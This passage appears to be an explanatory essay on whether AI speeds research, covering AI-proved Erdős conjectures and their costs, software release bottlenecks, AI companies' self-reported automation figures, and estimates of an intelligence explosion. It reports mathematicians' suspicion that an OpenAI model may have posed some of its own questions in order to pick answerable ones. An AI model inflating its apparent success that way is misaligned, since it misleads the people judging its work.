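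Those 17 are only about 2% of the collection, but hardly anyone can have read the rest by then, since the model can evidently write proofs faster than experts can read them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean check, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee, another mathematician, said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

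The model's success rate is hard to judge from this release. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, which would have let it pick ones it could answer. They suspect this because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked whether the model had posed any of the questions.

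*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoided this problem by fixing its list of conjectures in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, chose the 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered the hardest and most interesting. Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time per attempt, and only a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check counted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

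Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra many further attempts, often with larger budgets.

| | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each problem | 2 of 68 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

With eleven times the money, Astra solved two and a half times as many problems. Some of the money was spent on problems Astra could already solve, including one it solved in all six attempts. Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the 63 problems it never solved.

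Failures like these are easier to interpret than a drug's failure. Astra could check a proof at any time without waiting for a laboratory, so when it failed, it mostly lacked an idea that worked. Writing the proof in Lean was a separate obstacle. An OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). On some problems, Astra may have had the right idea but run out of money before it could write the proof in Lean.

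Announcements can also leave out the cost of failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten new results at about $2,000, or $200 each, counting only the problems the model solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's $10,000 includes the failures, and their problems may also have been harder.

One of the five solutions settles a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, which is how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every selection of members has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 meets this condition because its selections give each total from 1 to 15 exactly once. With powers of two, the largest member is half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 reduced it to 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the fraction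 can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

Nobody had to measure anything to find this out, so for 95 years the missing input was reasoning, including any mathematics developed along the way. The proof builds its sets using linear algebra, but mathematicians have only begun to study it, so it is too early to say how long ago someone could have thought of it. Astra also disproved a second conjecture with an elementary argument. Erdős and two colleagues had expected the opposite answer there too, and a wrong expectation may have delayed mathematicians, as the preference for pure catalysts delayed researchers at BASF.

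Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, and credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. Mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 for decades, and the 17 were solved in about three months.

Progress can be even quicker where a solution is an object that a program can check exactly. In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians look for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any point can be reached from any other in a limited number of steps. A public table records the best known network for 126 combinations of the two limits. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of the 126 combinations. The paper notes that older data are incomplete and that the timing alone doesn't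 prove AI caused the increase.

Erdős posed the questions in Bloom's list, so the results provide little evidence about who could have come up with them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) is often much harder than proving it. A computer can check whether a statement is true but not whether it is worth proving, so easy checking doesn't help much with that part of idea generation.

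### Software that more people write than use

Programmers also have cheap tests, but faster coding has led to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

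Suppose writing code became 2.8 times as fast and every other step towards a release took as long as before. By the formula for steps in series, releases would rise by 30% if writing code had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is crude, because the 2.8 figure comes from a 180% increase, the top of the range, and programmers may have put the extra code into larger releases rather than more releases.

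Developers spend much of their remaining time reading and testing other people's code, agreeing on what to build and fitting the parts together. Suppose a team writes 8 changes a day and can review 10. With AI, it writes 16 but can still review only 10, so it finishes a quarter more work and its backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 6 a day. The team could then finish more work only by reviewing faster.

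AI can review code as well as write it, so this limit may not last. The lack of extra downloads is harder to explain by a backlog of code awaiting review. Automatic tests check whether a program works, but developers find out whether people want it only by releasing it and waiting. That experiment is still slow, and users have limited time to try new programs.

More activity also doesn't necessarily mean faster work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and Iyer reports in *Does AI speed up research?* that in a follow-up with newer models, more participants dropped out because they didn't want to give up AI. This suggests they found it useful, but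 it also makes a fair comparison harder, because the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse to work without it.

Academic publishing has a similar queue, and a backlog can lead to more submissions. Iyer describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which too many papers exhaust the reviewers, who then make more mistakes, so authors submit weaker papers in the hope of getting lucky. One AI tool now reviews a paper in 20 to 40 minutes for $50. Whether the queue grows depends on whether such tools speed up reviewing as much as other tools speed up writing.

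### What AI companies measure in their own research

AI companies use their own models more intensively than almost anyone else, and they have begun to publish figures on this use. The figures in the table are the companies' own, as reported by Chan and colleagues and by DeBardeleben.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not what the code achieved |
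| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Counts how long agents ran, not how much they got done |

These numbers grew quickly, yet in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. Chan and colleagues also think the productivity gains so far have been too small for AI to start improving itself explosively, although they expect newer systems to come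 close.

OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays may overstate how much labour the agents add, because an agent's day can include hours of work that somebody later throws away. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's, the company would have 4.1 times as much labour as before. In the production function with r = 0 and equal weights, that would double the pace of research even with no additional experiments. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but DeBardeleben points out that the company had more computing power too, which may explain part of the increase.

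The kind of work that AI can do has changed faster than these totals suggest. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie et al., May 2025) argued that AI systems had good ideas but couldn't carry them out. In one benchmark, models had to reproduce published AI papers from scratch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 1.8% of the checks on whether its code ran properly. The evidence that the ideas were good was weaker. Zhu and colleagues had an AI model review 28 papers by AI systems, and its reviews flagged weak experiments in all 28 and doubtful novelty in 25.

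By July 2026, engineering was no longer the main obstacle for AI agents doing research, at least in two cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, had a similar result.

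Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own answer. Still, we would expect this result if the bottleneck had moved from carrying out experiments to judging which ones matter. In the earlier study, where AI ideas lost their appeal once people had tested them, the researchers supplied the engineering and the judgement about how to run the experiments, whereas here the agents had to supply both.

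### Research taste against computing power

A company can speed up its AI research by choosing better experiments, which takes research taste, or by running more of them, which takes computing power. As in the search models, better choices stop helping once nearly every experiment succeeds. More computing power has no such limit, but it costs money and takes time to build.

Iyer thinks taste is the scarcer of the two. People acquire it over years of seeing which projects work out, and AI companies can't easily create training exercises for it, because nobody can rerun the history of a field thousands of times with different choices. The argument comes from an opinion piece by two research assistants, who say AI has taken over much of their routine work but little of what senior researchers do.

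A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which Iyer summarises, compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. An AI agent is like a robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people overlooked, but none above it. As of March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice doesn't give two weeks' worth, because the first run has already picked the apples within reach. A person who has picked the same number may have taken some from higher up and can keep going.

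Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems fit this description fairly well. It solved two of them on every attempt, but failed to solve most of the others despite repeated attempts.

Thinking without testing may similarly stop being productive after a while. DeBardeleben describes a system by Pal and colleagues that linked scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and finding new connections, but the new concepts were no further from its starting point. He suggests that by then a fresh start or an experiment might be worth more than another round. This is only one system, and a better reasoner might keep making progress for longer.

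There is also evidence that AI is acquiring some ability to judge research ideas. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations, AI systems predict better than human experts which ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Some of this evidence comes from Anthropic. But DeBardeleben cites a test in which models were far from reliable at ranking scientific hypotheses. The results could differ because AI research has many recorded experiments to learn from, while other scientific fields have fewer.

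Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much faster AI research would go if researchers made better choices with the same computing power. The closest figure comes from eight AI researchers, who guessed that research would go six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their guess covers every skill, not only the ability to make better choices.

Computing power looks scarce because extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments in the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, AI systems couldn't set off an explosion in progress through better software alone. But they think it's an open question whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones and might learn to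 predict more. A training run can take three months or longer, and a good prediction saves that time only if people trust it enough to skip the run.

AI agents that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments to test their ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In ten of the interviews, participants mentioned limited computing power as a reason for companies to keep their best models for their own research instead of selling access. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay.

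Seventeen of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study expected AI to master coding first, then take over parts of research and eventually run whole projects. One said a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at AI research. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that the step from coding to research is larger than that. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They had probably seen stronger models, but they also had more to gain if the forecast was right. The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through contacts and recommendations.

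The most optimistic calculation does not account for the shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the "returns to research effort", which is how quickly AI adds to the research workforce relative to how quickly improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and the number stayed in that range, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

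That result also requires that no other bottleneck appears. The estimates are uncertain, and a true value slightly below 1 would reverse the conclusion. Chan's co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work firsthand and have a stake in it, but the paper acknowledges both the condition and the uncertainty.

Training data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, training may have to wait for laboratory results, so the shortage of tests would slow both the training of models and the research they do.

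### Telling a shortage of ideas from a shortage of tests

The record so far cannot show whether AI research lacks good ideas or computing power, because companies have increased both together. A company could find out by randomly assigning its research teams to two groups, then giving one group extra ideas and the other extra computing power.

| What a group receives | Result if ideas are scarce | Result if tests are scarce |
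|---|---|---|
| More ideas of the usual quality | Faster progress | A longer queue |
| Twice as much computing power | Little change | Up to twice the progress |
| A better ranking of the ideas it already has | Little change, because it can test them all anyway | Faster progress |

A field can also have plenty of ideas and tests but no ideas that are good enough. It would then need a better source of ideas, and none of the three gifts would help much. The Erdős problems look like an example. After Astra's many failed attempts, people and other AI systems solved another dozen of the 68 problems within weeks, many of them with OpenAI's unreleased model. More attempts by the same model had achieved little, but a different model made rapid progress with the same kind of test available. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because OpenAI's model didn't have to produce a Lean proof for $300, and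 OpenAI may have spent more on each problem.

A similar comparison in AI research would mean giving a new model and an old one the same computing power for experiments and seeing which produced larger improvements. Outsiders can't do this, since the companies own both the models and the chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Economists could then use actual spending to estimate how easily one of these can replace another, instead of assuming that every company uses the same share of its computing for research.
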